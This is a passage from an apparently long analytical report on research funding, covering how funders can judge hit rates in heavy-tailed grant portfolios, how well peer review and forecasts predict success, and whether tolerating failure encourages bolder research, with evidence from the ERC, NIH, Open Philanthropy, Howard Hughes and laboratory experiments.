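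The average of a heavy-tailed sample is unstable because a small sample usually misses the rare large successes. The measured average therefore tends to be too low until a large success arrives and makes it far too high. More grants help less than they would if returns followed a bell curve. With a bell curve, 100 times as much data makes the typical error 10 times smaller, compared with only about three times smaller for the tail exponent of 2.3 that Othman estimated for startup returns.

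A funder will usually learn its hit rate long before it learns the average value of its grants. It should track both, but put less trust in the average if removing the best grant would change it completely.

### When a lower success rate is good news

One reader of *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* took the fund's good results as a sign that it was too cautious, which seems to imply that worse results would have been more encouraging. In the discussion that followed, someone imagined a bag of "golden tickets," "sure things" and "duds" to work out when that could be true.

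Suppose a safe project always succeeds and is worth 2. A speculative project has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, so it is worth 10 on average. The table compares two funders that each draw 20 projects from the pool.

| Projects | Expected success rate | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|
| 16 sure things and 4 long shots | 82% | 72 |
| 4 sure things and 16 long shots | 28% | 168 |

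An outsider who sees only a low success rate should guess that the funder backed mostly long shots, and should expect more from its future grants. But a low success rate isn't necessarily a good sign about the grants it has already made. If the funder with 16 long shots and four sure things had exactly four successes, all 16 long shots must have failed, and the portfolio was worth only 8.

A lower success rate can therefore be good news about a funder's strategy if long shots are worth more on average than safe projects. This applies to an observer who counts large and small successes alike and doesn't know how many long shots the funder backed. The funder knows that number, or could if it kept records, so each additional failure among its long shots should make it less optimistic about them.

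The person who proposed the bag analogy also doubted that real grants were so all-or-nothing. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, can be useful in several ways, so its results are more likely to range from small to very large. If such a group failed repeatedly, a funder should lose confidence in it. A few modest successes would be a reason to expect larger ones.

The reader who had wanted more risk agreed about GovAI but worried about how funders choose. When the value of grants is heavy-tailed, a fund that prefers typical, safe-looking proposals may reject the few that would have been most valuable. In an extreme case, its choices could be worth less than a random selection of applicants, although the reader thought this implausible for the Long-Term Future Fund.

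Suppose a funder expects its best 20% of grants to produce 80% of the value, and they produce only 50%. Projects may vary less than the funder thought, its selection process may be rejecting the outliers, or it may just have been unlucky. The funder can't tell which explanation is right from its success rate alone. If it is rejecting outliers, it should change how it chooses grants. If bad luck is the likely explanation, it might do better to spend less time on borderline applications and more on attracting good ones, so that it can make more grants.

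### When almost everything succeeds

A very high success rate is easier to interpret than a run of failures. If each of 20 projects had an even chance of failing, the chance of at most one failure would be about 1 in 50,000. A funder that reports 19 successes from 20 supposedly risky grants has probably backed safe projects or set a low standard for success.

Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, claims that this happens throughout publicly funded science. He estimates that close to 100% of grants claim success in their final reports. When he asked funding agencies how many projects had failed to deliver their promised breakthroughs, they said there were none or that they didn't provide such information. He blames incentives, since the researcher, the university and the funder all look better if a project succeeds. The explanation is plausible, but he admits that the evidence is circumstantial,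 and his figure rests on his own inquiries rather than a systematic count.

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, offers a better test. It began in 2007 to back "high-risk/high-gain" projects, and its grants last about five years and average around €2 million. *The ERC pioneering years* (ERC, 2024) describes how panels of outside scientists graded a random sample of about 40% of the projects from its first seven years of funding calls.

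| Grade | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Scientific breakthrough | 20% |
| Major scientific advance | 58% |
| Incremental contribution | 20% |
| No appreciable contribution | 2% |

The same projects had a success rate of 98%, 78% or 20%, depending on which grades count as success. The 20% that received the top grade is the closest to a hit rate, because the ERC told the panels to reserve that grade for revolutionary work, such as a new paradigm or a tool that had spread rapidly through a field. This share ranged from 16% to 25% over the seven rounds of grading. Most of that variation could be chance, since even a round of 225 projects with a true rate of 20% would often give a figure up to five percentage points too high or too low.

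The ERC argues that some risky projects are bound to fail, so a complete lack of weak results among them would suggest that its selection panels had avoided risk. It found a considerable number of weak results and concluded that the panels had accepted a moderate amount of risk.

The grading panels considered about 65% of the projects high-risk and high-gain. These included 83% of the breakthroughs, which implies that roughly 26% of the high-risk projects were breakthroughs, compared with about 10% of the others. The European Research Council (2021) reported that 88% of the high-risk projects in the 2020 round had led to a breakthrough or a major advance, compared with 81% of all projects.

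The ERC takes this as evidence that funding risky research doesn't lower performance. But if these projects were in danger of failing, 88% is surprisingly high. The panels already knew the results when they judged the risk, about seven years after the ERC chose the projects, and a project that changed its field may look bolder in hindsight. Scientists may also miss their original goal and still discover something important. The ERC left out a few projects for unusual reasons, such as ending early, and some of those may have failed.

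Other evidence also suggests that the ERC's selection panels were cautious. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, found that ERC applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to win grants, even among applicants with excellent publications. The penalty was larger for people early in their careers. An earlier version of the study, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, discloses that Veugelers had sat on the ERC's governing council. That version used novelty as a proxy for risk, while the published abstract mentions only novelty.

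Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that the difference was slight and that many novel researchers did win grants. The study measured novelty from the journals that applicants had cited in past papers, and its authors hadn't seen the proposals. But she wrote that the ERC had come to see its feasibility test as counterproductive for high-risk work, and had removed it from the first step of selection.

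The ERC seems to take some risks, but fewer than its mission implies. Its grades are still far more useful than a claim that nearly every project succeeded, because outside scientists gave them and had a definition of a breakthrough to work from.

### What to record in advance

A funder should record in advance what result would make it change its criteria, along with its definition of a hit, a forecast and a review date.

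The definition of a hit should be specific enough for an outsider to apply. A funder of AI safety research might count a project as a hit if at least three AI developers adopt its method, or if it leads a government to change a rule. The funder should also have a separate category for extraordinary successes, as one reader of Sempere's review suggested.

The forecast should include how firmly the funder believes it, for example Beta(1, 9) rather than 10%. The review date should allow for delay. The ERC waits until two years after a project ends to review it. A funder that reviews sooner should also write down what share of hits it expects to see by then.

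The funder can choose which result would lead it to change its criteria by working out how often each possible rule would give a false alarm or miss a problem. The next table shows these rates for 40 grants, assessed when nearly all the hits should be visible.

| The funder changes its criteria after | If the true rate is 10% | If it is 5% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hits | 1% | 13% | 45% |
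| One hit or none | 8% | 40% | 81% |
| Two hits or fewer | 22% | 68% | 95% |

Suppose the funder breaks even at a hit rate of 5% and starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior. One hit in 40 grants would lower its estimated hit rate to 4%, while two would leave the estimate at 6%. The funder should therefore change its criteria if 40 grants produce fewer than two hits. This rule has an 8% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 10%, and a 19% chance of missing the problem if the true rate is 2%.

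If the funder started from Beta(5, 45), its estimate of the success rate would still be 5.6% after 40 failures in a row, so no result from these grants could bring the estimate below the break-even rate. By working this out in advance, the funder would learn that it needs a larger test, or that it should ask whether it has good reason to be so confident.

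## Whether funders can pick hits in advance

Whether a funder should choose its grants more carefully or spread its money more widely depends partly on whether people can predict hits well enough to justify the cost of trying. Some funders have checked their own forecasts, and researchers have compared reviewers' scores with later results. Because hits are so rare, most of this evidence is about more ordinary success.

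### Funders' own forecasts

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, checked its grant investigators' forecasts. Prieto (2022) reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that the investigators had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false.

He measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.250, and Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217.

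Statisticians split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to how often such events happen. It was about 0.25 here because about half the events happened. Calibration error is small if, for example, events forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and here it could have been as high as 0.25. Open Philanthropy's resolution was 0.037, which implies a calibration error of only about 0.004. The staff knew roughly how uncertain they were, but they weren't very good at telling successes from failures.

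More effort might have improved the forecasts, since the staff made most of them in seconds or minutes. Prieto wasn't sure the improvement would be worth the extra time.

The forecasts were less reliable at the extremes. Events that staff thought less than 10% likely (6% on average) happened 12% of the time. An investigator who made the same error about a hit would undervalue the grant by half. But there may have been as few as 40 of these predictions, in which case only about five of the events happened. Events that staff thought more than 90% likely happened just over half the time, though there were only eight such predictions.

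Investigators usually scored their own predictions, so they may have been unintentionally generous. They also chose what to predict, and most of Prieto's examples are milestones, such as whether a grantee would have staff in two more European countries or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. A funder could predict these milestones well without knowing which grants would become hits.

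The Brier score is also easy to misread when the event is rare. Suppose 5% of a funder's grants become hits. An investigator who gives every grant a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.048, far better than 0.217, but can't identify which grants are more likely to become hits. A second investigator, also perfectly calibrated, gives a fifth of the grants a 20% chance and the rest 1.25%. This investigator scores only slightly better, at 0.042, yet the favoured fifth contains 80% of the hits. A funder that forecasts hits should therefore look at resolution, and compare its Brier score with the score for always giving the base rate.

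GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar check of 198 forecasts, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that its researchers thought unlikely happened a little more often than they expected, and likely ones happened a little less often. For example, of the events they gave a 17% chance on average, 25% happened. Such forecasts are too extreme, and moving each one towards the average, the remedy for the optimizer's curse, would improve them. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, so a project that misses its first deadline may be late rather than failing.

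### What review scores predict

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has a much longer record. Reviewers' scores give each application a percentile, with lower numbers being better. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these percentiles with the results of more than 130,000 grants made between 1980 and 2008. The grants with the best scores led to the most papers, citations and patents, according to The Scientist's *Study*. Clancy explains in *What does peer review know?* that the pattern weakened but remained when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar careers in the same year and field. The scores seemed most informative among the very best applications.

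Other analyses were less encouraging. In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015) tested whether reviewers' scores for 6,873 heart and lung grants could separate those that produced a paper in the top 10% by citations for its topic and year from those that didn't. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a better score than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.52. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect test would get 1.

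These grants produced an average of two highly cited papers each, so that isn't quite a test of finding hits. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, got a similar result from Li and Agha's data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since the NIH seldom funded anything worse by then. Percentile scores predicted which of these grants would get more citations than the median with an area under the curve of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Among the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

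A funder would gain little from scores this weak, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 5% of proposals would become hits, the funder backs the top-scoring 20%, and the scores follow bell curves.

| Area under the curve | Hit rate among the proposals funded |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 5% |
| 0.52 | 5.5% |
| 0.54 | 6% |
| 0.70 | 11% |

In the earlier example, the funder with 60 proposals could draw grants at random and save the cost of investigating. To match that, close investigation had to raise the hit rate from 5% to about 6.8%. This would require an area under the curve of about 0.59, which is higher than NIH reviewers achieved in either study.

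These results are more consistent with Li and Agha's than they seem. In the analysis by Fang and colleagues, each percentile point of improvement in a grant's score was associated with about ten more citations on average, and the median grant had 128. But citations varied so much among grants with the same score that the scores explained only about 1% of the variation. An agency with thousands of grants can benefit from this small average advantage, but a funder with 20 would probably never notice it.

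### Why funded grants can't settle the question

Studies of funded grants can make reviewers look worse than they are. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) illustrates the problem with a test for trainee pilots. The correlation between test scores and completing the training was 0.64 overall, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The test was no worse, but these applicants had such similar scores that other differences mattered more.

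The NIH select almost as strictly. They funded 17% of the 39,337 applications that Lindner and Nakamura examined, and 97% of the funded applications had scores in the top 30%. Reviewers might be very good at recognising hopeless proposals, but a study of funded grants would show almost none of that skill. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and later citations in a smaller programme, but only 227 of its 2,063 applications were funded.

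The few weaker-looking applications that get funded aren't typical either. About 15% of the NIH grants went to applications with worse scores than some that were turned down. Officials picked them after reading the reviews closely, and often negotiated changes before funding them. If such a grant succeeds, the officials may have spotted something the reviewers missed, or the changes may have fixed the problems the reviewers found.

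This makes it harder to learn from the 165 heart and lung grants that the NIH funded with 2009 economic stimulus money after they missed the usual cutoff. They did about as well per dollar as ordinary grants, but they weren't a random sample of rejected proposals, and Wang points out that finding no clear difference doesn't prove there was none.

Different reviewers also make different choices. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected if other reviewers had scored them. A funder could check for this in its own process by giving some applications to a second, independent panel. If the two panels often disagree, the funder knows before any research results come in that the scores can't be very good predictors.

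### Golden tickets and programme directors

An average score can hide an unusual proposal that one reviewer loves and the others dislike. A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund such a proposal even if the rest of the panel would reject it, much like the gold awards at the Gates Foundation. Villum Fonden, a Danish research foundation, has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials for its 2027 financial year. Many rejected proposals may have a supporter on the panel. In one set of Swiss applications, 53 of the 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who had rated them above the funding line.

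Wang tested the idea on the 10,625 rejected conference papers mentioned earlier, which date from 2017 to 2024. The aim was to identify which of them the conference should have taken if it had room for 10% more papers than it accepted. Wang measured success by citations over two years, converted into a percentile among submissions from the same year. The golden-ticket rule favoured papers whose highest score was far above the second highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers.

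| How to choose among rejected papers | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 points | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 points | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 points | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Golden-ticket rule | −1.1 points | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The golden-ticket rule did about as well as a lottery, and the papers it chose did 7.75 points worse than those with the highest average scores. Wang also compared pairs of papers with the same year, average score and number of reviewers, where only one of the two had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Among the 698 pairs with known citations, having such a reviewer made almost no difference.

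This is good evidence against relying on a single high score, but real golden tickets may work better. A reviewer who can use only one might save it for a proposal they believe in for reasons the score may not reflect. Wang's measure can't show whether a rule finds more hits, because replacing an average paper with the year's most cited one in a set of 100 would improve the result by only half a percentile point. Wang also couldn't find citation records for about three in ten of the rejected papers.

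At ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, programme directors choose projects themselves after seeing the reviews. Wang describes a 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney, who found that the directors tended to choose proposals that divided reviewers and ones that reviewers called creative. These projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. This suggests that a knowledgeable person can choose more unusual projects without getting worse short-term results. The study doesn't show that the directors found more hits, or that their choices were better than the highest-scoring alternatives would have been. The directors also supervise projects closely, so good results may be due as much to their management as to their choices.

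### Predictions that nobody can rewrite

Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, proposes a stricter test for people who claim to spot important research early. Before anyone can know the results, the forecaster fixes a date, a pool of candidates, a rule for judging them and a method for calculating how well a random draw from the pool would do. The forecaster then picks a fixed number of candidates and publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, a code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. The list can stay secret until the results are in, so a funder could make predictions about its applicants without embarrassing the ones it expected to fail.

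A method for picking hits must be compared with a random draw from the same pool of candidates. Gracia called a medical research topic a "champion" if the number of papers on it per year tripled within three years and reached at least 100. Only 1.4% of all the topics he tracked did this, compared with about 22% of those in his candidate pool. Random picks from that pool would look about 16 times better than chance if they were compared with all topics. Funders would make the same mistake if they compared their grantees with researchers in general rather than with applicants.

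Gracia also shows that trying many methods can produce an impressive record by luck. He had tested hundreds of methods, so he shuffled the results 20,000 times and kept the best score each time. In the shuffled results, the luckiest method found 47 champions in 120 attempts, compared with an average of about 27 for a random draw. The regrantor with the best record may likewise have been lucky.

He then applied his rule to eight research funders. For each funder and each year from 2017 to 2022, he took up to 20 topics from the pool, choosing those that appeared in the most grants from that funder.

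| Who chose the topics | Share that became champions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the pool | 22% | not given |
| Gates Foundation | 21% | 14 to 29% |
| NIH | 21% | 14 to 29% |
| US National Science Foundation | 26% | 19 to 34% |
| French National Research Agency | 27% | 20 to 36% |
| Wellcome | 29% | 21 to 38% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 35% | 23 to 49% |
| European Commission | 36% | 28 to 45% |
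| UK Research and Innovation | 36% | 28 to 45% |
| Gracia's detector | 71% | 62 to 78% |

Five of the eight funders did no better than chance could explain. The European Commission and UK Research and Innovation were clearly ahead. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative was also ahead, but its result is based on only 46 topics.

The comparison puts funders at a disadvantage because they aren't trying to predict which topics will produce the most papers. A fashionable topic can grow quickly without being valuable. Gracia also searched for exact topic names, so he missed grants that described a topic in other words. Topics that appear in many grants are probably large already, and large topics rarely triple. When Gracia picked the topics with the most papers, none of his 120 choices became a champion.

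The much higher score of Gracia's detector deserves little weight for now. He has a financial interest in Loxyn, which sells the detector's lists, and he hasn't published how the detector works or how it chooses its pool. He also developed it on these same years, whose results he already knew. He has sealed six new lists for a fairer test, but their results aren't due until 2029 and 2030.

The NIH had funded 56 of the 63 champions on the detector's list before they appeared there, typically almost five years earlier. But NIH grants covered so many topics that this reflects broad funding more than an ability to pick champions in advance. About 21% of the topics in the pool that the NIH had already funded became champions, almost the same share as in the whole pool.

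### Can language models do better?

Some researchers are testing whether language models can predict research results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and asked which idea had performed better. Models without special training did about as well as guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on 6,000 older pairs and that could look up earlier papers got 77% of the newer pairs right. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports the same accuracy from a much smaller model.

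Wen and colleagues also compared their system with human experts on 45 pairs of ideas. The system got 64% right, and groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, got 49%. The difference is only seven pairs, and each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair, far less than a grant investigator would. The ideas also came from published papers, which leave out many failed projects. On 35 unpublished projects, the system's accuracy was also 64%.

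Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked a model to rank proposed changes to AI systems by how well they would work. With no past results to study, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true order. Results from earlier experiments on the same system raised this to 0.77. In one test of 13 models, the worst model with past results beat the best model without them. Funders might likewise improve their judgement by keeping good records of old proposals and how they turned out. But the experiments in the study mostly adjusted systems that researchers already understood, and their results were easy to measure.

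Models do worse in other sciences. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they rated a result. The best models in that test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, already have successors that may do better.

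Even if the experts' overall accuracy is low, they could help a funder if they can say which proposals they are able to judge. The funder could then rely on them for those and choose among the rest at random.

There is less evidence on grant proposals. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this is partly because funders usually keep rejected proposals and reviewers' scores confidential. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) compared models' scores with experts' scores for Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994 and found an average correlation of only 0.22. The best model's correlation was 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full proposals. Even perfect agreement would show only that a model could reproduce the experts' scores, not that it could find hits they would miss.

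### How to test reviewers fairly

According to Lindner and Nakamura, the ideal test would be to fund proposals at random across the whole range of scores, without changing the proposals. Few funders would pay for proposals they considered hopeless, but funders could run a more limited version.

Reviewers would first estimate each proposal's chance of becoming a hit and remove any that might do harm. The funder would then run a partial lottery like the Swiss one, but with a broader group of proposals in the draw. Later, outsiders who hadn't seen the estimates would judge the results of every applicant, including those the funder rejected.

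The draw lets the funder see whether winning proposals with higher estimates did better than other winners, without worrying that staff had hand-picked the exceptions. The funder can also compare winners with losers to see how much difference the money made. The draw has to include proposals with quite different estimates, or the funder will run into the same problem as in the pilot test.

Following rejected applicants without a draw is cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret. If a rejected project becomes a hit with someone else's money, the funder probably underrated it, but the rejection may have done little harm. If a rejected project never starts, nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded. The funder may also lose track of applicants. It could ask them for permission to get in touch in two or three years, then contact a random sample to avoid hearing only from the successful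 ones. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down more than 600 applications in the year to March 2023, so a sample of 100 would have covered about one in six.

A small funder couldn't finish the full test alone. It would need about 340 grants in each group to tell whether proposals with high estimates become hits 10% of the time and those with low estimates only 5%, at the error rates used earlier. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 grants in its whole existence, and only some of those could have gone into a draw. Several AI safety funders could run the test together if they agreed on what counts as a hit. They could also get an answer from fewer grants by asking the judges to grade every project, but reviewers who can predict good work may still be unable to predict hits.

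## Whether tolerating failure produces more hits

Even if funders can't predict hits well, they may affect how many occur. Researchers who expect to lose their funding after a failure have a reason to propose safer work. Suppose 10% of bold projects become hits and no safe ones do. If a funder supports only bold projects, then tightens its criteria after a run of failures, and half of its researchers switch to safe ones, its hit rate falls from 10% to 5%. The funder might then see the lower rate as a reason to tighten its criteria again.

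This is a danger only if researchers take bigger risks when a funder forgives early failure. A funder that promises to be patient also gives up some of its freedom to stop weak projects.

### Manso's model

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how to pay someone to try something new. In his model, a researcher works for two periods and in each can use a known method, try a new one or avoid working hard. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, the researcher learns that it is probably better than the known one. If it fails, they can go back to the known method.

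Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 50% chance of being one that succeeds 80% of the time and a 50% chance of being one that never works, so a first attempt has a 40% chance of success. Over two periods, using the known method produces one success on average, while trying the new method first produces 1.02, so the new method is barely worth trying.

The researcher's reward depends on how the funder pays. The table shows the average reward if each success that counts is worth one unit.

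| What the funder rewards | Known method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Every success, but funding ends after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Only success in the second period | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The threat of losing funding makes the known method the better choice for the researcher, even though the new one is just as promising. Rewarding only late success encourages the researcher to try the new method, because an early failure carries no penalty and what they learn from it can help them succeed later. A fixed salary would also remove the penalty for failure, but it would give the researcher no financial reason to work hard.

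Manso found that a funder should sometimes even pay a bonus for an early failure. This applies when the new method is so likely to fail at first that a failure is better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried it. The funder must then also reward late success, or the researcher could earn the bonus by doing nothing.

The funder has to convince researchers that it will keep funding them after an early failure. Stopping may be the cheapest choice at that point, but a researcher who expects it will play safe from the start. A series of short contracts therefore works less well than one long contract, and sometimes can't persuade the researcher to try the new method. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new ideas in 25 branches. The bank set a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of the team's experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained, "If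 we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

In Manso's model, the threat of losing funding discourages slacking, so it can still help if slacking is a bigger problem than caution. The model also assumes that the funder sees only results. A grantmaker who can see what a researcher tried could reward a good test of a bold idea directly, whether or not the idea worked.

### The lemonade stand experiment

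Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager described a profitable strategy in the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was by the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price.

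Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. Some got a fixed wage, some half of all their profits, and some half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. Two more groups were also paid half of their profits from the last ten rounds, but their game would end after ten rounds if they hadn't earned enough by then. One of these groups would get $2.50 if that happened, like the "golden parachute" a company might give a departing executive.

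| Pay scheme | Early choices outside the business district | People who ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of late profits | 82% | over 80% |
| Half of late profits, with the threat | 47% | 45% |
| Half of late profits, with the threat and the parachute | 59% | 65% |

People who couldn't lose money early explored the most, were the most likely to find the best location, and made the highest average profits over the whole game. The threat of being removed from the game eliminated this advantage, since people could earn enough to stay in by following the old manager's advice.

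The evidence that the parachute helps is weaker. The last two figures in the right-hand column exclude people whose game ended early (18% of one group and 27% of the other). When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's position after ten rounds, the threat still did harm, but the parachute's benefit was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants on a fixed wage spent less time on each decision and kept worse records, so removing the penalty for failure wasn't enough. *Incentivizing Creativity* (Bradler, Neckermann and Warnke, 2016), another laboratory experiment, also suggests that generosity alone does little. Competing for prizes substantially increased people's creative output, but an unconditional gift of extra pay did not.

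The lemonade game was a favourable test for tolerance because a better location always existed and participants could find it within an hour. A researcher may spend years on an idea before finding that it doesn't work. The result also needs confirmation. An attempt to repeat the main comparison, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, began in March 2025, and the AEA RCT Registry lists it as ongoing.

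### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 reviewers for the NIH advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his grant application because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would probably lose his funding if it failed. The project led to a method for altering chosen genes in mice, for which he shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. His story doesn't show how many other scientists took such advice, or how many ignored it and had to close their laboratories.

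Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (*Incentives and Creativity*, 2009) looked for more systematic evidence by studying the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit that funds scientists rather than specific projects. It appointed them for five years and usually renewed the appointment at least once. The first review was fairly lenient and the second much stricter. Scientists who lost their appointment got two more years of reduced funding while they looked for other support. By contrast, a typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a defined project and was hard to renew after a failure.

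Because Hughes appointed scientists who were already very successful, Azoulay and his coauthors compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than with average NIH grantees. They narrowed this group to people who resembled the Hughes scientists on the factors that mattered for appointment. They then weighted the scientists by their estimated chance of being appointed and compared how each group's output changed over time. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), an early version of the study followed 73 Hughes scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 prize winners until 2006.

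A Hughes appointment led scientists to publish an estimated 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published an estimated 35% more flops, defined as papers that were cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for age. Their research topics changed more and were more novel, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

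Azoulay and colleagues see the extra flops as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. But the number of flops rose by about the same percentage as the number of papers, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share of papers in the top 1% rose by roughly 41%. Risks that paid off unusually well could explain that increase, but so could more money or better staff. The changes in the scientists' research topics are better evidence that they were exploring.

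Other explanations are possible. A Hughes appointment brings prestige, which may attract citations and talented students. Hughes may also have been good at finding scientists who were about to do their best work, even among people with similar records. The study couldn't rule this out, because Hughes didn't choose its scientists at random. Even if the programme did cause the improvement, this comparison doesn't show whether the tolerance mattered more than the longer funding, the detailed feedback or the freedom to change projects.

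### How public funders treat risk

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined whether the NIH penalises risky work when deciding whether to renew grants. They studied 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015 and measured risk in four ways. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for differences between researchers, institutions and grants.

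| What made a grant risky | Fall in renewal rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Its results were extreme | 9.5 percentage points | 20.5% |
| It disrupted earlier research | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| The researcher moved away from past work | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| It differed from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

The penalty was larger for new investigators and in more novel areas of research. But novelty itself was associated with a higher renewal rate, so the NIH wasn't simply rejecting unfamiliar work. These figures probably understate the penalty, because Azoulay and Greenblatt could study only projects that had won a first grant.

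Some penalty may be sensible, since a funder shouldn't renew every project that took a risk and failed. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the NIH went too far, partly because patents cited the renewed risky grants more often than the safer ones. But a few excellent grants could raise that average, so it doesn't show how well the risky grants that narrowly missed renewal would have done.

Renewal decisions also don't show how researchers respond to the penalty. The 2022 study of the European Research Council by Veugelers, Wang and Stephan offers some evidence. It compared applicants who won grants with those who didn't (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025, *The geography of novel and atypical research*). Early-career winners were more likely to do risky research afterwards than unsuccessful early-career applicants, but more senior winners showed no such effect. Because only the winners received money,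 the study can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effect of funding.

Ke and colleagues also describe a 2018 study of Japanese research that compared competitive grants with funding that institutions distributed internally. Competitive grants produced more novel work on average, but only among high-status scientists, and were associated with less novelty among low-status scientists. Both studies suggest that secure funding may matter most to people who don't yet have a reputation to protect them.

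### What researchers say they would do

Researchers can survey people about funding schemes that hardly exist, but respondents don't always do what they say. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at 150 large US research institutions to imagine receiving a grant. They randomly varied its size and length, then asked how it would change the professors' research.

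Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Making a grant 15 to 30% larger or longer changed the chance that a professor would choose a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points. Most grants last six years or less, and the average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably has more influence on who applies than on what the winners do.

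This seems to conflict with the European study, where only early-career scientists became bolder, but the two studies addressed different questions. Winning any large grant might make a risky project possible for a young scientist, while an extra year of funding might do little to relieve their worries about finding a permanent job. The results could also differ because people don't always do what they say they would.

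In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme for COVID-19 research, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite this as evidence that funders shape research. But the scientists were asked to imagine removing every constraint at once, so their answers are weak evidence of what forgiving one failed grant would do.

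Bloch and colleagues (2026) studied the Villum Experiment, the Danish programme that gives reviewers golden tickets. According to Wang, they used interviews and surveys to find out how grantees perceived risk. Those methods can show whether researchers felt free to attempt something bold, but not whether the programme produced more hits than ordinary funding would have.

### The cost of promising to continue

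Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, who worked with Kerr on the venture capital study, make the main argument against tolerance. A funder that promises not to stop projects early gives up the money it could save by doing so. Because those savings matter most for the most radical projects, a tolerant funder may decline to fund such projects at all.

The earlier example of staged funding, a $1 million project with a 10% chance of producing $8 million, shows how this could happen. The table compares that project with a safer one that costs the same and has an equally accurate pilot, but is worth more on average.

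| Project | Average gain if the funder can stop | Average gain if it has promised to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $2.4 million | $440,000 | $200,000 |
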